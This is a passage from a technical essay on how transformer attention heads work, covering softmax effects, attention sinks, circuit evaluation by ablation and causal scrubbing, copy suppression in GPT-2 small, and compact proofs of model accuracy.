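One remedy is to multiply all scores by c log N, where N is the number of tokens and c is a constant. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers this for texts of about a million tokens, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) uses it in its proofs because softmax attention otherwise cannot stay on a few positions in arbitrarily long texts. But it makes the QK table even less informative on its own, because the ratio of two weights becomes N^(c(s_j − s_k)), so even the ratio depends on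 the text's length.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a related result for whole models. If a copy of a text repeats the last token once more, the model's final vectors for the two versions become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that position information fades with distance. At the limited precision of real hardware, the model may be unable to distinguish them. They also gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, a row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. It started to answer "one" when the row was about 300 digits long, but a hint to check carefully improved its answers a lot, which suggests that the zero was still available to the model.

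### Priority

Softmax also lets a head follow a conditional rule that no single score encodes. Suppose token A scores 10, token B scores 5 and four filler tokens score 0. When both A and B are in the text, A gets an attention weight of 0.993. When A is missing, B gets 0.974. The head attends mostly to A if it is present and otherwise to B, although B's score is 5 in both cases.

If B writes some output and A writes nothing, the head writes that output only when B is present and A is absent, even without a negative entry in either table. Many heads use the first token of the text as B, their default, which makes that token an attention sink.

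A longer list of priorities needs a wider range of scores. For A to get at least 90% of the attention when 1,000 other tokens score just one level below it, each step down the list must lower the score by at least log 9,000, or about 9.1. If a head's scores span 20, it has room for only two such steps. The required step grows with the number of competing tokens, so a priority rule that works on a short text can fail on a long one.

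### Counting

The denominator adds up repeated tokens, so a head's output also depends on how often each token occurs. In the text with one "Vancouver", one "Montreal" and four fillers, the output for "English" was −0.44. With a second "Vancouver" it rises to −0.15, and with a third it becomes +0.05. Each "Vancouver" adds e^3 to the numerator and each "Montreal" subtracts e^4, so the output is positive only if "Vancouver" occurs more than e, or about 2.7, times as often as "Montreal". The two tables alone are therefore not enough to predict whether the output will be positive on a given text.

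A head can count even if its QK matrix is all zeros. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses such a head in its proofs. All its scores are zero, so every visible position gets the same weight, and the output is the average of what each position writes. If positions with some property write 1 and the rest write 0, the average is the share of positions with the property. A researcher who looked only for large QK entries would overlook this head.

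An average preserves proportions but not counts, since "a b" and "a a b b" are both half a's. Recovering the count requires a fixed reference, and *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses a special token at the start of the text. If c matching tokens have the same score as the start token and everything else gets almost no attention, the start token's weight is about 1/(c + 1), which is 0.5 for one match, 0.33 for two and 0.25 for three.

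*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a similar construction in which the query attends to every copy of its own token. Each of the c copies gets a weight of about 1/c, and an MLP layer then has to turn 1/c into c. This gets harder as c grows because consecutive values of 1/c get closer together. For example, 1/20 and 1/21 differ by about 0.002.

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys results on idealised transformers, including a kind in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position (the leftmost if there is a tie). Such a transformer provably can't decide whether a text has more a's than b's, no matter how many layers it has. A softmax transformer can, by counting each a as +1 and each b as −1 and checking whether the average is positive. So someone who reads only the largest entries in each head's QK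 table is roughly describing a kind of model that can't do some things softmax transformers can.

Softmax transformers can also express a whole logic of counting statements, which is enough to check whether parentheses match. They can also check whether the number of a's is at least the square of the number of b's. But these results only prove that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find, and the proofs often assume unlimited numerical precision. For example, a softmax transformer can in principle decide whether a text has an even number of a's, but it is very hard to train one to do so, apparently because changing any one letter changes the answer. Lin and Barcelo add that nobody knows exactly what softmax transformers can express, or even whether they can do everything that top-key transformers can.

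### Rules in GPT-2 small

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for these behaviours in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They wanted to replace lists of example texts, the usual way to explain an SAE feature, with explicit rules taken from the model's parameters. They considered three types of rule:

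- A skip-gram rule says that a key feature followed later by a query feature turns on an output feature, such as a Canadian city followed by "speaks" turning on "English".
- An absence rule says that another key feature, such as "Montreal", suppresses the same output.
- A counting rule says that the output depends on how often the features occur.

They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head, with 2,048 features, and used existing SAEs with 24,576 features to describe what the head reads. For an output feature with encoder direction u and input features with directions d_q and d_k, they computed two numbers:

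value score of k = d_k^T W_V^T u

pair score of q and k = d_q^T W_Q^T W_K d_k

Value scores and pair scores are OV and QK entries expressed in features instead of tokens. Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. The team kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest pair scores. They then ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs in one of two ways. The first multiplies the pair score by the value score and uses only the model's parameters. The second runs the model on a small set of texts and measures how much the output feature responds to a change in each pair score.

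The skip-gram rules predict that an output feature is active if, for any pair on its list, the query feature is active at the current token and the key feature is active there or at an earlier token. This prediction ignores the softmax denominator. The test compared it with the real activations of 100 features per head, on the texts that activated each feature most and on random texts that did not activate it.

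Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. One first-layer feature needs little more than a single rule, "If" followed by "then". Ranking pairs by their measured effect rather than by parameters gave higher recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) with fewer pairs, but lower precision (the share of predicted activations that are real). They report precision and recall only for all layers together. For individual layers, they plot the F1 score, which combines the two measures. F1 is generally lower in later layers, where features also need more rules.

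This success is weaker evidence about the denominator than it seems. The denominator matters most in texts that contain the skip-gram but fail to activate the feature because other tokens have drawn attention away. Random texts that do not activate the feature rarely contain the skip-gram, so the test includes few such cases. Friedman and colleagues say that the test favours recall over precision. Their texts were also at most 64 tokens long, which limits how much attention can be diluted.

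### Distractors in GPT-2 small

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took a strong pair of query feature q and key feature k for each output feature, then checked for a distractor, another key feature with a higher pair score for q and a negative value score. One first-layer feature activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but much less if the address contains "twitter". The pair score with "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". (Multiplying these by how active the features are gives the contribution to an actual attention score.) The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so almost all of its suppression comes from taking attention away from "://", which makes it very close to the "Montreal" that writes nothing.

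How common are such distractors? Friedman and colleagues give several figures:

| Where | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | over a fourth | features in the first layer |
| Introduction | over a third | skip-gram features, in a sentence about the first layer |
| Results | a majority | skip-gram features, with no layer named |
| Appendix | a chart by layer, rising in later layers | output features in each layer |

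A precise percentage would be misleading. The chart can explain why the overall share is higher than the first layer's share, but not the difference between a fourth and a third, which may come from counting all features in one case and only skip-gram features in the other. The definition also changes between the results section, which chooses the key with the highest value score and then the query with the highest pair score for that key, and the appendix, which chooses the pair with the highest product of the two scores.

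All of these figures count features for which the parameters contain a possible distractor, not how often that distractor suppresses anything. The search covers 24,576 input features, so it could easily find a distractor that never occurs in the same text as the skip-gram. It can also miss distractors, because it considers only one pair per feature.

Friedman and colleagues therefore also looked at real text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For features in the first layer, they also took texts with the skip-gram, found the token that most strongly activates the distractor, and added one to four copies of it at the start. The output feature became less active with each copy. This is good evidence that distractors suppress features, but any added token takes some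 attention, and a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the drop comes from that alone.

Something similar happens in a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers used their account of the attention heads involved to find character sequences that hijack those heads and disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

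There is less evidence for counting rules in GPT-2 small. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few, such as a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times, but they do not estimate how common such rules are. Their method would also miss some rules of every type, because it assumes that the key features that determine a head's output also determine where it attends. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and then write whether that token is an adjective. A single pair of features may also not be enough to explain an attention score. A match between "if" and "then" could raise the score a lot, while the distance between them lowers it by just as much.

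## How does a head do nothing?

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when the text contains nothing the head responds to. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to a special token marking the beginning of the text. In the paper's example, the value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the beginning marker, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise. A position that takes up unneeded attention, usually the first token, is called an attention sink.

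Spreading attention evenly would not have the same effect, because the head would then write the average of all the values. Those values could in principle cancel out, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a head concentrates its attention on one position, its output can be close to zero only if the value at that position is small. If that position gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value is longer than V, and the output has length at most δ, then the value there has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). For example, with 90% of the attention on one position, values of length up to 5, and an output no longer than 0.1, the value there has length at most 0.67.

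### How the first token becomes a sink

A sink needs a key that scores well for most queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models produce one:

1. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so each head applies its OV matrix to that token with a weight of one, whatever the rest of the text contains.
2. This turns the token's residual stream vector towards a direction that an early MLP layer amplifies, and the MLP layer adds enormous values to a few coordinates.
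3. The normalisation step before each later attention layer divides by the size of the whole vector, which shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing. What remains is nearly the same vector whichever token comes first.
4. W_K turns this vector into nearly the same key on every text. In heads with a sink, most queries lie closer to this key than to the others.

In the seven models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary entries set off this process when placed first, though they rarely do so elsewhere.

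In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B gets a high attention score because its key points in a similar direction to most queries, even though the key is much shorter than average. The token's value is also much shorter than average, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

GPT-2's sink forms differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes it to the query bias, the first MLP layer's processing of the position vector, and the structure of W_K. Disrupting any of the three weakens, removes or moves the sink. W_QK leaves out the query bias, so that matrix alone doesn't fully explain the sink.

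### A score counts only relative to the sink

Suppose a query can attend to one candidate key with score s and a sink with score c. The candidate's weight is

A = e^s / (e^s + e^c) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − c)))

This is the logistic function of s − c. It rises from nearly zero to nearly one as s passes c, so the sink's score acts as a threshold:

| Candidate's score | Weight if the sink scores 1 | Weight if the sink scores 5 | Weight if the sink scores 9 |
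|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A score of 3 can therefore mean that the head reads the candidate or that it ignores it.

The sink also changes how much a token's weight depends on the other tokens. In the earlier example, adding "Montreal" (score 4) cut the weight of "Vancouver" (score 3) from 0.83 to 0.26. With a sink that scores 5, "Vancouver" gets 0.12, and adding "Montreal" lowers this to 0.09, a drop of about a quarter instead of more than two-thirds. While the sink holds most of the attention, the softmax denominator is roughly e^c, so the weight is roughly e^(s − c) and depends little on the other tokens. Tokens that score above the threshold compete with each other again. If "Vancouver" scored 8 and "Montreal" 9, adding "Montreal" would cut the weight of "Vancouver" from 0.95 to 0.27.

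The threshold is different for each query, because the sink's score is the dot product of its key with that query. What matters is the difference

s_ij − c_i = q_i^T (k_j − k_sink)

A head may read "keep" for one query token and ignore it for another, even if both tokens have the same QK entry for it. Subtracting the sink's score would put the rows of a QK table on a common scale, where zero means the candidate and the sink get equal weight. Unlike Lee's centring, this would need little information about the text, since the sink's key hardly changes. But that key depends on what earlier layers did to the first token, so it doesn't appear in a table computed from token embeddings. With rotary encoding, the sink's score also depends on its distance from the query.

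### Large weights on small values

How much a head takes from a position depends on both the attention weight and the length of the transformed value, because the head writes their product, A_ij W_O W_V x_j. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, which is smaller than the vector of length 0.5 that results from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this in BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words. Earlier researchers had noticed that many BERT heads attend heavily to the token that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They suggested that these heads were doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared each attention weight with the length of the vector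 it multiplies. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator, so heads that attended to it more tended to take a shorter vector from it. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06. When they multiplied the weights by the vectors, the separator contributed little.

Length is a better guide than weight, but even a short vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. A long vector can also be uninformative if it is always the same. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) finds that the sink's value varies much less than the values of other tokens. A constant value adds the same vector at every query position, scaled by the sink's weight there, so it works much like a bias of variable strength.

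### What happens without the sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they stored only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. With 1,024 recent tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones reduced the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

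Losing an almost empty position does so much damage because of the softmax. Removing the sink takes a large term out of the denominator, so every other weight grows. In the example with "Vancouver", deleting the sink would raise its weight from 0.12 to 0.83, and the head would write at nearly full strength when it should write almost nothing. Models differ in how much they depend on the sink, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without its first tokens.

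*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of removing the attention sink in Mistral-7B, where about 60% of all attention goes to sink positions. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over its last 64 keys harmed the model more than switching the head off. This result is expected if the sink lets the head do nothing, since a head that does nothing is less harmful than one that writes an average of unrelated tokens.

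### Why models learn sinks

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the sum-to-one rule, and suggest that models use the first tokens because every later position can attend to them. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3, and 18% of heads in their standard model met this threshold. They then gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. They call it a key bias, but unlike the bias b_K, it competes for attention as a separate position and does not cancel. With this change, 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink, none used the first token, and the loss was practically unchanged.

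When Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value at a large nonzero vector instead, the heads' attention moved from the extra key back to the first token. They also trained a model that replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each score, so the weights need not sum to one. The sink almost disappeared, but it came back when they made the sigmoid weights sum to one. Together, these results are the best evidence that sinks give heads a harmless place to put attention that has to go somewhere.

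Barbero and colleagues argue that heads that do nothing benefit the whole network by slowing the mixing of information between positions. Every attention layer adds to this mixing, and too much of it makes the vectors at different positions too similar. If they are right, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The share of heads that give the beginning marker over 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small models trained to test the effect of text length, sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones.

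Their direct test of mixing is harder to interpret, because removing the beginning marker may break much more than the model's control of mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without the marker. But in small models they trained with a fixed marker, removing it also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

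Sun and colleagues emphasise head dimension, which gives a head room to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. When they trained models of about 7 billion parameters, 4% of heads had sinks with 8 dimensions per head, and 46% did with 128. Sinks did not need the enormous activations that help to create them in existing models. An extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with sinks only fell from 46% to 45%.

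The sum-to-one rule may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull towards the first token in Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention. It has to measure this differently, so the two effects may not be the same.

### Sinks that write something

Some sinks do more than absorb attention. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens. In DINOv2-G, an image model from Meta, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. A second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and their heads wrote nearly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting.

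Interventions confirmed that the two types of sink differ. Zeroing the short values barely changed the model's final representations, while zeroing the broadcast values changed them a lot. Replacing a broadcast value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so these sinks seem to write mostly the same thing for every image. The two types look identical in an attention pattern, and only the OV circuit distinguishes them. Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, so it is premature to assume that every first-token sink in those models is empty.

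### Giving heads another way to attend to nothing

Designers have tried to make sinks unnecessary by letting a head reduce its output directly. In the table, Z is the ordinary softmax denominator, and the subscript i marks quantities that depend on the query position:

| Design | Effective weight on position j | What happens to the first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one softmax | e^(s_j) / (Z + 1) | Small models still need it |
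| Learned sink term b | e^(s_j) / (Z + e^b) | Shrinks, but may remain in some heads |
| Learned key with zero value | e^(s_j) / (Z + e^(c_i)) | Disappears in small models |
| Gated output | g_i e^(s_j) / Z | Disappears or weakens |
| Rescaled weights | α_i e^(s_j) / Z + β_i / N | Weakens |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)) | Almost disappears in models up to 1 billion parameters |

Adding one to the denominator is equivalent to adding a position with score 0 and an empty value. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the one with e^b, where each head learns its own b. This would help someone reading QK entries, because the threshold would be a fixed model parameter. But reports disagree about whether this term replaces the old sink. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds that gpt-oss no longer has sinks on real tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the same kind of term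 in another model and found that the first token was still the main sink in several heads. The final design left the term out.

One possible reason is that b is the same for every query. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) criticise learned sink terms for this in *Affine-Scaled Attention*. A first token provides a threshold that varies with the query. So does the extra key of Gu and colleagues, which did remove the first-token sink. Bae and colleagues' method multiplies the softmax weights by a factor α_i, computed from the query position, and adds β_i/N to the weight of each of the N positions. In their 1-billion-parameter model, this lowered first-token attention more than a learned sink term did. But when α_i falls below its running average, β_i becomes positive, so the head reads an average of the text instead of nothing.

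A gate multiplies the head's output by a factor computed at the query position and leaves the softmax unchanged. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the gate has to depend on the current residual stream vector to prevent strong sinks. Strong sinks remained when the gate was constant or depended only on the position or the token's embedding. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* still finds sinks in Qwen3-Next, a model with gated attention, but they are weaker than in other models.

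Gating also adds a factor that W_QK and W_OV do not contain. With one gate per head, the head's usual output at query position i is multiplied by a number g_i, so a large attention weight may again lead to a small output. With a separate gate for each of the head's coordinates, the OV matrix becomes W_O diag(g_i) W_V, where diag(g_i) is the diagonal matrix of the gates. The head then has a different OV matrix at each query position.

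Even when a gate eliminates one kind of sink, another kind may become more common. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, the number of sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

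## How much of a head do weight-based accounts explain when tested?

An attention sink, a crowded softmax denominator or a rotary encoding can mislead someone who reads a head's QK and OV matrices. To measure how much this reading misses, researchers replace the activations it leaves out and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. The result depends heavily on the replacements, which can be average activations, activations from an unrelated text or, in the most severe test, the worst possible values.

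### A circuit of 26 heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, "John", in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference over all the sentences is 3.56.

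The team attributes this to 26 heads, most of which take part in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it, and write information about where the first one was. Two of these are induction heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the queries of later heads.
3. Those later heads, the "name movers", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

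The information moves from the first step to the second by V-composition and from the second to the third by Q-composition.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit mainly by changing activations, and used the parameters as a supporting check. For example, they multiplied the vectors at name tokens by each name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They had no time for similar checks on the QK matrices of the heads that detect duplicates, and they don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Their scores therefore measure how well they picked the heads, but don't test whether someone could predict attention from W_QK.

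They judged the circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the difference that remains when they replace the output of every head outside the circuit C with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The MLP layers run as usual.

- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the effect.
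- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to stay close after losing any set of the circuit's heads.
- **Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some other heads are gone.

Completeness matters because a model may have two mechanisms that each suffice alone. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful but incomplete. In a similar case, removing all the name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over, an example of self-repair. A smaller circuit without these backups came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would favour the less complete circuit.

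The 26-head circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original effect. It also looked complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the entire effect, so the circuit is incomplete. The team could not interpret how these sets combined heads from several classes.

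### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a stricter test. The tester starts with a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what each part represents, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

Suppose we hypothesize that one part of a model checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Its activation on a list starting with 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation on a list starting with 8. The other numbers that feed into it should not matter, so they can come from any list. The method makes all such swaps together, working backwards from the output. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

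Redwood Research prefers to replace an activation with one from another text rather than set it to zero or to its average, because those values may give the later layers a vector they never normally receive. An activation from another text has all the usual properties and lacks only the information about the current text. That matches what researchers usually mean when they call a component irrelevant. A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct, because the test only checks which inputs the model treats as interchangeable, and some wrong hypotheses predict this correctly.

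### What the simple account of induction misses

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. According to that account, an induction head's queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and its keys come only from what the previous-token head read one position back.

They measured loss after tokens where induction is especially useful. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. Their score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. The simple account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. They then added to it step by step:

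| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
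| Also allows for unusual behaviour of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The account of the values was nearly right from the start, while the account of the queries was the weakest. The gain from using three tokens suggests that these heads match more than one token, as Olah expected of the QK circuit. The joint scores are close to the products of the three separate scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36), so moderate errors in each part combine into a poor joint score.

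Some of the missing loss was caused by the test itself. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy carries the same information as the token itself, so the head can read either one. But when the researchers took the attention pattern from another text, the heads attended to positions that held copies in that text but not in the original. Treating these heads as if they always read the current token fixed this and raised the query score from 87% to 97%.

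The result was therefore consistent with the claimed mechanism, but it showed that other things matter too. Few experts had believed otherwise. Before seeing the result, some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* guessed roughly how much the simple account would recover. As with the names circuit, this test did not cover part of the problem. The induction heads still calculated their own attention weights from whatever inputs they received, so nobody had to predict a weight from the QK matrix.

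### Three scores for one circuit

Variengien, who co-wrote the paper on the names circuit, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. When he allowed only the circuit's connections between heads, along with all the MLP layers, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. When he specified more of the paths, it kept 22%. The results varied between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, but the averages over 100 sentences should be accurate to within roughly 6 points.

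Variengien gives two reasons why they are so far below the original 87%. One is that activations from another sentence do more damage than averages, because a head that outputs a name from the wrong sentence adds misleading information, while an average mostly removes information. This part of the drop comes from the test, so it is only weak evidence against the circuit.

The other reason for the drop does count against the circuit. The original test removed whole heads but left every connection between the remaining ones. For example, the name movers could still read the induction heads' output directly, although the circuit diagram has no such connection. Scrubbing removes these extra paths, and part of the drop comes from losing them. Variengien still thinks the circuit is among the best small descriptions of this behaviour, but also thinks that many other paths contribute in ways nobody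 can summarise briefly.

### Copy suppression

Two heads in the names circuit lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary text and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the names task it does the same to "Mary", because the name movers have predicted it.

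The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues computed an OV table using the first MLP layer's output in place of the raw embeddings. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most when it attended to that token. For the QK table, they used each token's unembedding vector as the query, because the query should represent what the model currently predicts. The highest-scoring key was the same token in 95.7% of cases.

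GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token might also pass this QK test. To rule this out, the test was repeated with the current token as the query instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker. In Olah's notation, the QK circuit matches say(X) at the query with X at the key, and the OV circuit turns X into the opposite of say(X).

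They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression:

- On the OV side, what the head writes from each token could only lower that token's own logit.
- On the QK side, the head could only write from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. For all others, it wrote an average.

To score the result, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let D_all be the divergence from the model's normal predictions after replacing the head's whole direct effect on the logits with an average, and D_rest the divergence when only copy suppression remains. Then

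share explained = 1 − D_rest / D_all

The share was 76.9% on a large sample of web text. It was 81.1% with only the OV restriction and 95.2% with only the QK restriction.

The last figure makes the QK account look more complete than it is. The restriction determines which positions can contribute, but each keeps its original attention weight, so the result still includes the effects of the softmax denominator and any sink. When the team also restricted the queries to unembedding directions, they recovered less of the head's effect. They acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

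Even so, this is much stronger evidence for reading parameters than the names circuit provides, because the tables cover the whole vocabulary and the test uses ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues call their account of L10H7 the most comprehensive description of a language model component at the time. They also found heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models. L10H7 may be an unusually easy case, since many heads have several unrelated behaviours.

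### When is a partial account enough?

A description that leaves out a quarter of a head's effect may still be good enough for some tasks. Copy suppression explains 88.1% of L10H7's effect in the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the model's predictions most. Someone who only wants to know why the model avoided an obvious repetition may not need an account of the remaining effect.

Wang and colleagues also used the names circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. The circuit relies on finding the name that occurs twice, so they repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. The model then wrongly preferred "John" in 23% of sentences, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

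Wang and colleagues used an incomplete account of the circuit to predict correctly that the model would make mistakes on these sentences, though they admit that someone could have thought of the sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which they had not studied, and they could not fully explain how the mistakes happen.

A partial account is much less useful for ruling out rare failures. An account can score 77%, or even 99%, on average and still be completely wrong on a few inputs. Skip-gram rules, which predict most feature activations but ignore the denominator, can also fail in this way. To guarantee that there are no such failures, a test has to cover every possible input.

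### Proving that a model is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of QK and OV circuits to prove guarantees of model performance. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers, biases or layer normalisation. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

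The QK table shows that the attention score depends almost entirely on the key token and rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. The head therefore gives about 3.4 times as much attention to 40 as to 39. The OV table shows that the head then copies whatever it attends to.

For example, if the input is 63 and three copies of 62, the head gives 63 an attention weight of 3.44/6.44 = 0.53 and the 62s a combined 0.47. A typical diagonal OV entry exceeds the other entries by about 22. The logit for 63 is therefore higher than the logit for 62 by about 0.07 × 22 = 1.5, which is enough to make 63 the output but leaves little room for error.

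The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model, and the compute required grows exponentially with input length. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which is difficult because every attention weight depends on all four tokens.

Gross and colleagues get around this by using the convexity of softmax. Take the correct answer and one wrong answer. Let m_j be how much full attention to position j would favour the correct one, and let d be the contribution of the direct path. The correct answer then wins by

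Σ_j A_j m_j + d = (1/Z) Σ_j e^(s_j) (m_j + d)

Since Z is always positive, it can't change which answer scores highest. Leaving aside the small effects of token order, the rest is a sum with one term per position. For the input 50, 10, 30, 20, this sum is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. If the model gets both of those right, it must get the mixed input right too, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

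This proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input, and it guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. That figure is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler inputs that stand in for it. The proof would also take far too much computation for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 125 trillion combinations of three tokens.

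Cheaper proofs consider only two tokens at a time:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check combinations of three tokens | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Check combinations of two tokens | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a simplified QK table | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Two tokens, without separating averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

These proofs assume the worst case for each part of the model separately, even if those cases can't happen together. For example, a proof might combine the most harmful direct path, which occurs when the last token is 5, with an attention pattern that occurs only when the last token is 60. Separating a token's average effect from its variation reduces this problem and doubles the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

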